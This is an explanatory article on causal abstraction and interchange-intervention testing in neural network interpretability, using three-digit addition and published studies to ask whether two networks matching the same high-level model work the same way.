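# Judging Two Neural Networks Equivalent Because Both Match the Same High-Level Causal Model

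## How is a neural network tested against a high-level causal model?

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. According to the Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the subject, such a network is a closed, deterministic system, so anyone who has the weights can follow every operation from input to output. This still leaves open what method the network uses to solve its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such methods, and causal abstraction is a theory of when a proposed method faithfully describes a given network. To apply the theory, a researcher writes a small program with named intermediate steps, called the high-level model, then changes values inside the network and checks whether the output changes as the program predicts.

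Some researchers apply this test to two networks separately and, if both match the same causal model, conclude that they work in the same way. Whether that follows depends on what a match consists of.

### Programs and networks as causal models

A causal model consists of a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a function for each variable that computes its value from the values of other variables. The model can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow into each variable from every variable its function uses. Variables with no incoming arrows are inputs, those with no outgoing arrows are outputs, and the rest are intermediate.

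*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using the task of adding three digits x, y and z. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) compares several rival causal models for the same task, two of which are enough to show how the test works. Model A first computes P = x + y and then outputs P + z. Model B first computes Q = y + z and then outputs x + Q.

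Programs A and B return the same sum for all 1,000 possible choices of three digits. A researcher who only enters digits and reads the sums therefore cannot learn which program a network resembles, or whether it resembles either.

A neural network is also a causal model, though much larger than the high-level one. Its variables are the neurons, and in the simplest networks each neuron's value is a fixed non-linear function of a weighted sum of the neurons in the layer below. Because both are causal models, a researcher can perform the same operation on each and compare the results.

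The test uses interventions, which replace a variable's function with a constant. Everything downstream is then recomputed using the constant, while everything upstream stays the same. For example, running model A on (1,2,3) with P fixed at 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12, even though x and y are still 1 and 2.

P can be set to any number, but choosing values for a group of neurons is harder because nobody knows in advance which activations would stand for 9. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by using a value from another run. The researcher runs the model on a source input, records the value of the variable of interest, and then runs the model on the base input with that variable set to the recorded value. With base (1,2,3) and source (4,5,7), the two programs behave as follows.

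| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output on the base | 6 | 6 |
| Intermediate value on the base | P = 1 + 2 = 3 | Q = 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Intermediate value on the source | P = 4 + 5 = 9 | Q = 5 + 7 = 12 |
| Output on the base after the swap | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

Models A and B now disagree, as they do for most pairs of inputs. If the source digits are x′, y′ and z′, model A predicts x′ + y′ + z and model B predicts x + y′ + z′. These are equal only when x′ − x = z′ − z, which is true for 6.7% of the million ordered pairs of inputs. If swapping some group of neurons always gives the output that A predicts, that output will differ from B's prediction for the other 93.3%.

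### What it takes to be an abstraction

A program is an abstraction of a network when interventions on the program and the corresponding interventions on the network always have matching effects. The word "corresponding" hides some work, because it presupposes a translation between neurons and program variables. Let $L$ be the network, $H$ the program, $b$ an input and $i$ an intervention on the network. Write $L_i(b)$ for the full state of the network, the value of every neuron, when it runs on $b$ under $i$. Three translations connect the levels: $\delta$ takes network inputs to program inputs, $\tau$ takes network states to program states, and $\omega$ takes interventions on the network to interventions on the program. Abstraction, in the notation of Pîslar and colleagues, then requires that for every input and every intervention under consideration

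$$\tau\big(L_i(b)\big) = H_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(b)\big).$$

On the left one intervenes and then translates. On the right one translates and then intervenes.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a group of neurons holds x + y. To compute the left side, the researcher overwrites those neurons with the activations they have on (4,5,7), runs the network on (1,2,3), and reads off the answer. To compute the right side, the researcher translates the overwriting into "set P to 9" and runs model A, which gives 12. If the network also gives 12, the outputs agree for this pair of inputs. If it gives any other answer, A is not an abstraction of the network under that translation, though another translation might still work.

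Before the equation was applied to neural networks, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) introduced a version of it for models with random noise in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, under the name exact transformation. They wanted to know when two descriptions at different levels of detail, such as the motions of gas molecules and the temperature of the gas, can both count as causal models of one system. Their cautionary example is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects, so two diets that raise it by the same amount can have opposite effects on heart disease, and studies of it contradicted each other. Because raising total cholesterol has no single effect, no exact transformation leads from the model with both kinds of cholesterol to the model with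 only the total.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that exact transformation is too weak to capture what people mean by abstraction. Any two models, however unrelated, are exact transformations of each other if the only permitted intervention is to do nothing and only one setting of the background conditions ever occurs in each. Another of their examples uses the freedom to choose $\omega$. It pairs a model in which X₁ causes X₂ with a model in which the variables have no connection, and the equation holds as soon as $\omega$ translates "fix X₁" into "fix X₁ and X₂ to the same value". To rule out such cases, Beckers and Halpern required that the translation work for every probability distribution over background conditions, that $\tau$ determine $\omega$, and that every high-level state be the translation of some low-level state.

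Beckers and Halpern also defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, which has become the usual one for neural networks. It requires the low-level variables to fall into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, with a leftover group that $\tau$ does not use. Each high-level variable must get its value from its own group alone. Some sensible translations do not meet this condition. For example, one can describe an object in the earth's gravity by its velocity, height and mass, or more abstractly by its kinetic and potential energy. Both energies depend on mass, so mass would have to belong to two groups. Beckers and Halpern accept the energy model as an abstraction, provided nobody intervenes on mass by itself, but it is not a constructive one.

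For model A, constructive abstraction assigns P and z to non-overlapping groups of neurons, which gives the researcher more to test. Swapping the group for P should change the answer on (1,2,3) to 12, and swapping the group for z should change it to 1 + 2 + 7 = 10.

When Geiger and colleagues applied the theory to neural networks in 2021, they chose constructive abstraction partly because it lets the program have far fewer arrows than the network. In a densely connected network, the neurons for P probably receive signals from z as well, and their activations may even correlate with z. If A is an abstraction of the network, those signals don't change the neurons' role in producing the answer. A probe, a second model trained to read information off activations, cannot establish this because it finds whatever correlates with the activations, whether or not the network uses it.

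### Alignment maps

The 2021 method looked for program variables in whole neurons, or sets of them, trying one candidate location after another. But a network's variables need not line up with whole neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network of two hidden neurons that computes the logical AND of two inputs, with True coded as 1 and False as 0. The weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and the network answers True if the two resulting hidden values add up to more than 1.8. It gives the right answer for all four possible inputs.

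The network can now be compared with a program that copies each input into its own intermediate variable and then takes the AND of the copies. With base (False, True) and source (True, True), swapping the first copy makes the program output True. Swapping the first hidden neuron gives the network 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so its output is False. The mismatch comes from choosing neurons as the units, because each hidden neuron carries a mixture of both inputs. If the researcher first rotates the hidden pair back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate, and then undoes the rotation, the network's output is True. With this rotation, the network agrees with the program on every swap.

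The function that re-expresses the activations in this way is the alignment map. It must be invertible, so that the researcher can return to ordinary activations after the swap without losing anything. Suppose a layer has $n$ neurons, and let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be its activations on the base and on the source. Let $R$ be an $n \times n$ rotation matrix, and let the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated activations stand for the program variable. Write $\Pi_k$ for the operation that keeps those $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. The interchange intervention replaces $h_b$ with

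$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big((I - \Pi_k)\,R\,h_b + \Pi_k\,R\,h_s\big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In words: rotate both sets of activations, take $k$ coordinates from the source and the remaining $n - k$ from the base, and rotate back. The network then finishes its computation from $h_{\text{new}}$. If $R$ is the identity, this is the older method of swapping whole neurons.

Each program variable still has its own separate group after the change, but the group is now made up of rotated coordinates rather than neurons. One neuron can contribute to several program variables, as the hidden neurons in the AND network do. In the terms of *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper that sets out the whole theory, the program is a constructive abstraction of the re-expressed network.

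If $R$ is read as a function, the recipe works for any invertible map, linear or not, and not just a rotation. The researcher therefore has to choose a map class, the set of maps that the search may use. Rotations suit the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks encode concepts as directions in the space of activations. Geiger and colleagues decline to build that conjecture into the theory, citing recurrent networks with "onion" representations that no linear map can separate. However, a very flexible map class makes the test trivial.

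### Interchange intervention accuracy

Exact abstraction is all or nothing: one failed swap refutes it. Networks that learn complex tasks hardly ever meet that standard, so researchers report a score instead. Let $D$ be a set of base and source pairs. Write $N(b \leftarrow s)$ for the network's output on base $b$ after an interchange with source $s$, and $H(b \leftarrow s)$ for the program's output after the corresponding interchange. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is

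$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N(b \leftarrow s) = H(b \leftarrow s)\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they are not. In a test against model A, the pair (1,2,3) and (4,5,7) adds to the score only if the network answers 12. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. The score also looks only at outputs, whereas the equation for abstraction compares entire states.

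A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have an IIA below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) works through an example by hand, using another AND network. Its hidden neurons take the values 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and it outputs True if their sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs. With two program variables to swap and 16 ordered pairs of inputs, there are 32 interchanges, and the network's output differs from the program's on six of them, for an IIA of 81.25%. One failure has base (False, True) and source (True, False). After the first variable is swapped, the program has True and True and outputs True, but the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs False. A single training update on a failed swap changed the weights slightly and raised the IIA to 100% without changing the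 network's answers on ordinary inputs.

That failed swap also put the hidden neurons into the state (0.45, 0.5). Each value occurs on some input, but no input produces both together. Interchange interventions in general can create new combinations of values, but every value they insert comes from a run on a real input.

The restriction exists because nobody knows beforehand what a pattern of activations means in the program's terms. Geiger and colleagues stipulate the meaning. If the neurons for P take a certain pattern on the input (4,5,7), then that pattern means 9, because P is 9 when model A runs on (4,5,7). If the same pattern also appeared on an input where P is 8, the abstraction would fail. A pattern that no input produces has no meaning under this rule, so there is no prediction to check. The digit network has 1,000 inputs, so there are at most 1,000 patterns to insert at any one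 place, out of a continuum of possible activations. A high IIA is evidence about those patterns, but what the network would do with the rest remains untested.

Even among real inputs, testing every pair is practical only for small tasks. Researchers can test a million ordered pairs of digit inputs, but there are far too many pairs of sentences to test them all, so they draw a random sample.

### Learning the map from the program's predictions

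A rotation of a layer with hundreds of neurons has too many degrees of freedom to guess. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues proposed learning it by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks, in a method called distributed alignment search (DAS). Pîslar and colleagues used this method to carry out the digit example on a real language model, the 12-layer GPT-2 small. They first trained the model to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then searched for the rotation.

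1. The researcher chooses a high-level model, a layer, and the number $k$ of coordinates that will stand for the intermediate variable. Pîslar and colleagues tried all 12 layers, with $k$ equal to 64, 128 and 256. Each layer's activations consist of 768 numbers for each of six tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads.
2. The researcher generates pairs of base and source inputs, performs each swap in the program, and records the program's output as the label. For model A, the pair (1,2,3) and (4,5,7) gets the label 12. Pîslar and colleagues trained each map on 256,000 examples.
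3. Starting from some initial rotation, the researcher performs the same swaps in the network and measures how far its outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to shrink the gap. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout.
4. The researcher computes the IIA on pairs held out from training.

The labels in step 2 come from the program, not the network, so the search finds the rotation that makes that program appear to fit best. If the researcher switches to another program or network, the search starts again and finds a separate rotation.

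In GPT-2, model A, the program that adds x and y first, scored higher than model B. Pîslar and colleagues think the likely reason is that GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it has access to x when it processes y, but not yet to z. But A did not match perfectly either. The three numbers were still separate up to layer 4, only the complete sum was left by layer 11, and in between every informative program fitted only some of the swaps. One program scored 100% at every layer, but its only intermediate variable is the total x + y + z. It fits any network that adds correctly, provided the chosen coordinates carry everything that bears on the answer, so its score is not evidence of the order of the additions.

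In other cases the fit was much closer. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and answer True if both pairs match or neither does. The natural program computes whether each pair matches and compares the results. With 16 neurons per layer and $k = 8$, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for this program in the first layer, where a brute-force search over sets of whole neurons got no higher than 0.60. In the third layer DAS scored 0.50, which is chance level, so a poor result at one layer does not rule a program out. Two other programs that also solve the task perfectly did worse in the first layer. A program whose only intermediate variable is whether the left pair matches scored 0.90, and one that only stores the first object scored 0.52. The test can therefore distinguish programs that give the same output on every ordinary input. However, these scores are somewhat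 inflated because they are the best of three runs and come from the training pairs.

Another result in the same paper shows that a perfect score does not prove that a network stores the variable being tested. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It matched a program with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car", with an IIA of 1.00. The researchers then searched for a second rotation inside the coordinates they had found, and it split them almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the coordinates stored the two words rather than the relation between them. Model A has the same ambiguity, because neurons that store x and y separately will pass the test for P just as well as neurons that store their sum. But the same check on the network for matching pairs found no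 trace of the individual objects.

As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the pair-matching task. No rotation raised the IIA when the hidden layer was small, but the IIA did rise when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take these results to confirm that DAS cannot construct new behaviour out of random structure. That seems right for the small networks, but in the very large ones DAS found rotations that moved the outputs towards the program's predictions, even though those networks had never been trained on the task.

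## How is the test used to compare two networks, and what has it found?

To compare two networks, researchers test each against the same high-level model and look at both scores. Suppose two labs have each trained a network to add three digits, and someone wants to know whether both networks add x and y first. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the shared model, the one high-level model against which both networks will be tested. Here it is model A, the program that adds x and y first.
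2. Fix a set of base and source pairs, and label each pair with the output that the shared model gives after the swap. The labels are the same for both networks.
3. Fit an alignment map to the first network, usually with DAS. Then start again and fit another map to the second network.
4. Compute each network's IIA on pairs held out from training.
5. Declare a match if both scores are high.

Each network gets its own map, so the two can differ in size, architecture and training data, which is much of the procedure's appeal. The procedure doesn't transfer activations between the networks, and the list of labels is the only link between them. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025), by contrast, transfers number representations directly from one network into another.

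The five steps leave many choices open, including which high-level model to use. If it is the trivial program of Pîslar and colleagues, whose only intermediate variable is the total x + y + z, two networks can both match it and have nothing in common except correct answers.

Researchers must also choose a layer, a number of coordinates $k$ and a map class. Most try several layers and keep the highest-scoring one, since two networks may perform the same computation at different depths. Trying more combinations gives each network more chances to reach a high score.

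The choice of pairs matters because some swaps don't change model A's output. This happens when x′ + y′ equals x + y, and a network unaffected by the swap would still get the pair right. With random digits, this happens for only 6.7% of pairs. On a task with a yes-or-no answer, it can easily happen for half of them, so a score of 50% may be no evidence that the network matches the model. Researchers also haven't agreed on how high the scores in step 5 have to be.

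### From two scores to one verdict

The inference from the two scores to a shared method can be written as an argument.

1. Under some alignment map in the chosen class, the first network has a high IIA against the shared model.
2. Under some alignment map in the same class, the second network also has a high IIA against the shared model.
3. A network with a high IIA against a high-level model solves the task by the method that the model describes.
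4. If two networks both solve a task by the method that one high-level model describes, they solve it in the same way.
5. Therefore, the two networks solve the task in the same way.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and experiments can establish premises 1 and 2, but researchers disagree about premise 3. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hold that alignment with a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient, because a network can pass the test without truly implementing the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers more support for the premise. It argues that if the aim is to explain one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what more anyone could demand than a causal explanation of this kind.

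However, the same paper gives a reason to want more. Suppose someone has learned to judge whether two pairs of faces match in the same way. If we think they have internalised the general program for this task, we expect them to cope when shapes and arrows replace the faces, so a claim about their method is partly a prediction about new cases.

People who compare two networks usually want predictions of this sort. For example, Sun and Toneva note that if a small network works the same way as a large one, researchers can study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one. That requires the similarity to extend beyond the swaps already tested, so premise 3 matters more when comparing two networks than when explaining one.

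Premise 4 depends on how much detail the shared model leaves out. Model A includes the sum x + y but not how a network computes it. Two networks could compute the sum in quite different ways and both count as running model A. Whether they work "in the same way" depends on what the person asking wants to know.

Even so, the procedure has an advantage over a vague claim of similarity because it specifies which variables the networks are supposed to share, the order in which they combine them, and the output predicted for each swap. Anyone who doubts the match can look for a swap whose output differs from the prediction.

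The test can also distinguish networks that behave identically. Such networks are easy to produce. Sun and Toneva generated 600 transformers, the type of network behind current language models, each running one of six programs for the same task. All of them are at least 96% accurate, so it is hard to tell from their answers which program each one runs.

Researchers have often used the test to find differences between networks. If one network matches the shared model and the other does not, they conclude that the two work differently. Unlike the argument above, this conclusion depends on assuming that the search would have found a good map for the second network if one existed.

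### BERT and an LSTM on sentence inference

The practice goes back to the 2021 paper in which Geiger and colleagues introduced the test for neural networks. The task in that paper was to read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A template generated the sentences, which contain many quantifiers and negations. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

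The shared model was a program based on natural logic, a system that works out the relation between two sentences from the relations between their parts. The program first compares matching words, then uses the results to compare noun phrases, then verb phrases, and so on up to the whole sentence. Geiger and colleagues made 13 simplified versions of it, each with a single intermediate variable, such as the relation between the objects of the two sentences.

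The two networks were BERT, a transformer that had learned from a large body of ordinary text before its training on this task, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that started from random weights. An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a state forward from each word to the next. Both networks got more than 99% of the training examples right, but on new examples BERT scored 88.5% and the LSTM 46.3%.

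This was two years before DAS, so Geiger and colleagues tried dozens of locations for each variable instead of learning an alignment map. They also used a stricter score than IIA. They took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and looked for the largest subset in which every swap between two members, in either direction, gave the output the program predicted. The program is an exact abstraction of the network on that subset.

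The largest subset for the relation between the objects contained 383 of the 1,000 examples in BERT and 7 in the LSTM. Across all 13 variables, BERT's subsets ranged from 5.5% to 38.3% of the examples and the LSTM's from 0.4% to 2.5%. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT partially realises the program's causal structure and that the LSTM does not.

The 38.3% score is not directly comparable to the higher IIAs in later papers because the two are on different scales. If nine in ten pairs of examples passed in both directions and the failures were scattered at random, the largest subset in which every pair passes would contain about 70 of the 1,000 examples. A subset of 383 therefore means that BERT follows the program consistently on a particular part of the data.

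Two things weaken the result. Geiger and colleagues required only one swap in each subset to change the program's output, so most swaps in a large subset could be ones that were supposed to leave the output unchanged. The evidence also barely favours this variable over the variables most similar to it. When they altered the program so that the first sentence's subject noun also fed into the variable, the subset shrank only from 38.3% to 37.2%.

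The study is also limited as a comparison of two networks, because the LSTM's test accuracy had already shown that it had not learned the task in any general way. It is not very surprising that a network that cannot do natural logic does not run a natural logic program. A better test of the method would compare networks that all succeed at the task.

### Counting in recurrent networks and transformers

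Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) ran such a trial in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. In the task, a network sees between 1 and 20 items, then a trigger, and must produce the same number of responses and then stop. They trained LSTMs, GRUs (another kind of recurrent network) and two-layer transformers, and analysed only networks with more than 99% accuracy. They used five random seeds for each condition.

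Two of the candidate programs keep a running count. The up-down program has a variable, Count, that goes up by one for each item and down by one for each response. A second variable, Phase, records whether the trigger has appeared. The program stops when Count returns to zero. The up-up program counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

The two programs always produce the same responses, but interventions affect them differently. Suppose the base sequence has one item, the trigger and one response, so Count is 0 and the network should stop. The source sequence has reached its third item, so its Count is 3. If the network stores Count and the researcher replaces the base value with the source value, the network should give three more responses. Grant and colleagues counted a trial as correct only if every remaining token was right. They fitted rotations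 with DAS on 10,000 swaps and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Network | Items and responses | IIA for Count (up-down program) | IIA for item count (up-up program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | different tokens | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| GRU | different tokens | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| LSTM | same token | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| GRU | same token | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Transformer with rotary position encodings | different tokens | 0.13 | not reported |

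When items and responses were different tokens, both kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU, matched the up-down program and neither matched the up-up program. The LSTM scored 0.99 for Phase and the GRU scored 0.94. By the five-step procedure, the two therefore solve this task in the same way.

That verdict did not hold after a small change to the task. When one token served as both item and response, the LSTM still matched the up-down program, but the GRU scored only 0.37. Grant and colleagues plotted the GRU's states and found that they moved along a line as the items arrived. At the trigger, they jumped back to the start of a parallel line and moved in the same direction again, at a speed that depended on the number of items. Neither counting program works this way. The researchers wrote a third program that does, but it reached an IIA of only 58% with a rotation.

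Grant and colleagues then replaced the rotation with a more general invertible linear map, and the GRU's score for Count rose from 0.37 to 0.99. So whether the two recurrent networks match on this version of the task depends on which class of maps is allowed. They do not conclude from the higher score that the GRU has distinct Count and Phase variables the way the networks in the first two rows do.

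The transformers failed to match the up-down program for a more basic reason. A recurrent network has to fit everything it will need later into the state it carries forward, and a running count is a compact way to do that. A transformer can instead use attention to look back at all the earlier tokens at every step. It also has trouble keeping a running count, because an attention layer can update the count at one token only if an earlier layer has already computed the count at the previous token. Each layer can therefore advance the count by only one step. Grant and colleagues prove that a transformer without enough attention layers cannot use this kind of running state, and their transformers had two layers to count up to 20 items.

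Instead, these transformers recompute the answer at every step. Grant and colleagues propose that each item counts as +1 and each response as −1, and that the network stops when the sum over the whole sequence reaches zero. To check that the transformer kept no running count, they replaced its entire activation vector at the latest token, after the first layer, with one from another sequence. In 96% of trials, the transformer responded as it would have without the swap. If the vector had held the count, the number of responses would have changed.

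The proposed program had an IIA of 0.80 in the transformers with rotary encodings, which supply information about each token's position. Those networks may have relied partly on position, because the number of items so far is easy to infer from it. When Grant and colleagues inserted filler tokens during training to break this link, the IIA rose to 0.935. They measured IIA by making swaps in the embeddings, the network's initial representation of each token, so the score is better evidence of what each token contributes than of how the network adds up the contributions. To test the addition, they used a one-layer transformer and a simplified task. They inserted extra contributions into the attention sum and could change, with 100% accuracy, where the network stopped.

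This is a much stronger case than that of BERT and the LSTM. All the networks had mastered the task, so comparing their answers could not have revealed the difference. The proof, the whole-vector swap and the success of a rival program all support the same conclusion as the transformers' low score for Count, which by itself might have meant only that DAS had missed the right rotation.

Grant and colleagues also compared GRUs of different widths. Many widths could solve the task, but wider GRUs tended to have a higher IIA against the up-down program. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the directions for two variables are more likely to be at right angles in a wider network, as a rotation requires. If so, a narrow and a wide GRU could use the same method and still get different scores. During training, IIA and task accuracy rose and levelled off at about the same time, so there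 was no sign that the networks first solved the task in some other way and later switched to counting.

### Language models and newer architectures

More recent work applies the test to pretrained language models. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?"

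One natural program converts both quantities to a common scale and compares them. Another compares the numerals, compares the units, and adds the two differences. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, on a base-10 logarithmic scale, the numerals differ by 1.96 in favour of 110 and the units by 2 in favour of metres, so 1.2 m comes out slightly longer. The two programs always give the same answer to an ordinary question. Sasaki and colleagues tested both, along with two others that keep some or all of the numerals and units separate. They chose their swaps so that exactly half should change the answer, which puts chance at 0.5.

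In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the program with the two differences had the highest IIA at every reported layer. The other three programs also scored above chance. Sasaki and colleagues found the same qualitative pattern in the other models, and it persisted when they varied the number of coordinates and the random seed of the search.

The four programs rank in the same order for each of these models, but that falls short of showing a match. The top-ranked program also can't be quite right, because it never makes mistakes, while the models often do when the quantities are close. In a separate analysis, Sasaki and colleagues predicted how strongly the Qwen3 model preferred one answer to the other. For close comparisons of metric lengths, the exact margin between the quantities explained only 2% of the variation in this preference. Two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which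 unit is larger, explained 76%. The same program could rank first for two models that weight these cues differently and so make different mistakes.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025), researchers used DAS on models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and found qualitatively similar results at all three sizes. In a filler-gap construction, a word such as "what" stands for something missing later on, as in "what she bought". The researchers scored each model by the change in the odds of the predicted next word at its best layer. The results are evidence that each model has some layer where this one feature affects the output, but a program with several steps would be a harder test.

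*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used interchange interventions to compare seven architectures, but did not compute an IIA against a program. The networks read a list of keys and values, such as A 2 C 3 F 9, followed by one of the keys, and had to supply that key's value. A network can do this by induction, recording at each value which key came before it, or by direct retrieval, connecting the key to its value only when the final key appears.

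To find out which, Arora and colleagues corrupted the relevant key in the list, which made the right answer very unlikely. They then restored the original activations at a single position in the input to the second layer. In the largest transformer, restoring them at the value brought the probability of the right answer from 5% back to 100%, which indicates induction. In the largest Mamba, a state space model designed to need less compute than a transformer, the same step left the probability at 5%. Restoring the activations at the final key brought it back to its original 90%, so Mamba seemed to use direct retrieval.

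Arora and colleagues then looked inside Mamba's layers. They found that a component called a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, was already passing on information about the keys. They revised their conclusion to say that Mamba does use induction, but makes the association and retrieves the answer within a single layer. The first swaps had missed this because they replaced activations only between layers.

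## If both networks match the shared model exactly, what do they have in common?

Suppose that model A, the program that adds x and y first, is an exact abstraction of both networks, so that each scores 100% on all million pairs of digit inputs. Real networks rarely do this well, and their errors raise separate problems. But the ideal case lets us check whether even perfect matches would justify concluding that both networks use the same method.

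Both networks add correctly, because a swap whose base and source are the same input is an ordinary run. They also agree on every matched swap, since both give the output that model A predicts. Finally, both match every model coarser than A.

### Matches carry over to coarser models

A coarser model could, for example, track only whether numbers are odd or even. This parity model computes the parity of x + y, combines it with the parity of z, and outputs the parity of the total. It is an exact abstraction of model A because the parities of P and z always determine the parity of P + z.

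Any network that matches A exactly must match the parity model too. Write $L$ for the network, $H$ for model A and $K$ for the parity model. Let $\tau_1$, $\omega_1$ and $\delta_1$ translate from the network to A, and let $\tau_2$, $\omega_2$ and $\delta_2$ translate from A to the parity model. Then

$$\tau_2\big(\tau_1(L_i(b))\big) = \tau_2\big(H_{\omega_1(i)}(\delta_1(b))\big) = K_{\omega_2(\omega_1(i))}\big(\delta_2(\delta_1(b))\big).$$

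The first step holds because A is an abstraction of the network, and the second because the parity model is an abstraction of A, so there is no need to test the parity model against the network separately. With base (1,2,3) and source (4,5,7), for example, the parity model combines an odd P with an odd z and predicts an even total. The network outputs 12, as A predicts, and 12 is even.

In their 2025 journal paper, Geiger and colleagues remark that exact transformations compose if the combined translations are defined, a general result they credit to a lemma by Rubenstein and colleagues. The condition matters because a coarser model usually has fewer variables to intervene on. If it has no counterpart of P, a swap of P has no translation, and the combined match implies nothing about that swap.

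*Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023), the first version of the paper, does not state this result in its main text, but it proves a theorem that helps explain why such chains work. A program is a constructive abstraction of a network exactly when one can turn the network into the program by three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values that play the same causal role. The third operation alone turns A into the parity model.

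The same version builds a longer chain from bubble sort, an algorithm that repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The full model has variables for every comparison, for the number being carried along the list, and for the list after each pass. Dropping the comparisons and the carried number leaves only the lists. Merging all the passes then gives each position in the list a single variable containing its whole history. Finally, keeping only the number on which each position settles leaves a model that turns unsorted lists into sorted ones without representing the steps in between. A network that exactly matches the full model also exactly matches all the simpler ones.

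### Two networks under one model

Two translations compose only if one ends where the next begins. A translation from a network to A therefore composes with one from A to the parity model. But the translations from two networks both end at A, so to get from one network to the other, a researcher would have to run one of them backwards, from A's variables to the neurons. This is usually impossible because many different network states translate into the same state of A.

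Some translations, such as rotations, can be reversed. If the translations from both networks to the shared model were reversible, one could translate the first network into the model and then the model into the second network. But the shared model would then have to be as detailed as the networks, which defeats the purpose of a high-level model.

Two simple networks show what can go wrong. Both correctly add three digits, x, y and z, but they differ at one hidden layer. In the separate-digit network, that layer has one neuron for each digit, and the next layer adds all three at once. In the left-sum network, one neuron holds x + y, another holds z, and the next layer adds the two.

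<br>

Both networks match model A exactly at this layer. P is represented by the neuron for x + y in the left-sum network, and by the neurons for x and y together in the separate-digit network. Swapping in the source values of these neurons gives x′ + y′ + z in both networks, so with base (1,2,3) and source (4,5,7), both output 12. Neither match requires rotating or otherwise transforming the activations, so stricter limits on alignment maps would not rule out either match.

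Model B, the program that adds y and z first, distinguishes the two networks. In the separate-digit network, swapping the neurons for y and z always gives x + y′ + z′, as B predicts. In the left-sum network, no swap at this layer always gives that result. The inputs (1,2,3) and (2,1,3) both put the layer into the state (3,3), but y + z is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. Because the states are identical, the two inputs must have the same effect when used as sources on any base. But on base (1,2,3), B predicts 6 for the first source and 5 for the second, so the network fails to match at least one prediction. A more flexible alignment map would not help, because it can only re-express information already in the layer.

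This example counts against the third premise of the argument from two scores to one verdict, that a network with a high score solves the task by the method the model describes. The separate-digit network has perfect scores against both programs. Taken literally, the premise implies that the network adds x and y first and also that it adds y and z first, but it does neither.

A researcher can replace x alone in the separate-digit network, which turns 1 + 2 + 3 into 4 + 2 + 3. The left-sum layer offers no general way to do this because it does not record x. If someone freezes each network up to this layer and trains the rest to compute x − y + z, only the separate-digit network can learn the new task. The correct answers for (1,2,3) and (2,1,3) are 2 and 4, but the left-sum network's frozen layer does not distinguish those inputs.

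In this example, the separate-digit layer's state still determines the left-sum layer's state, though not the reverse. But two networks that match A exactly need not have even this one-way relation. Suppose two copies of the left-sum network each have an extra neuron in that layer that the later layers ignore. In one copy the neuron records whether x is even, and in the other whether x is greater than 4. Both copies still match A exactly, but neither layer's state determines the other's.

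All of this concerns a single layer. The left-sum network has to read the digits before it can add any of them, so an earlier layer may match model B by holding all three digits separately, as GPT-2's early layers did. A researcher who searches every layer and keeps the best score may therefore find that both networks match both programs, and miss the difference.

### A model that every accurate network matches

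The less a shared model contains, the less two networks must have in common to match it. Geiger and colleagues note in the 2023 version that a causal model with only two variables, an input and an output, can represent any input-output behaviour. The last model in their bubble sort chain is of this kind, and it abstracts a network if and only if the network sorts every list correctly.

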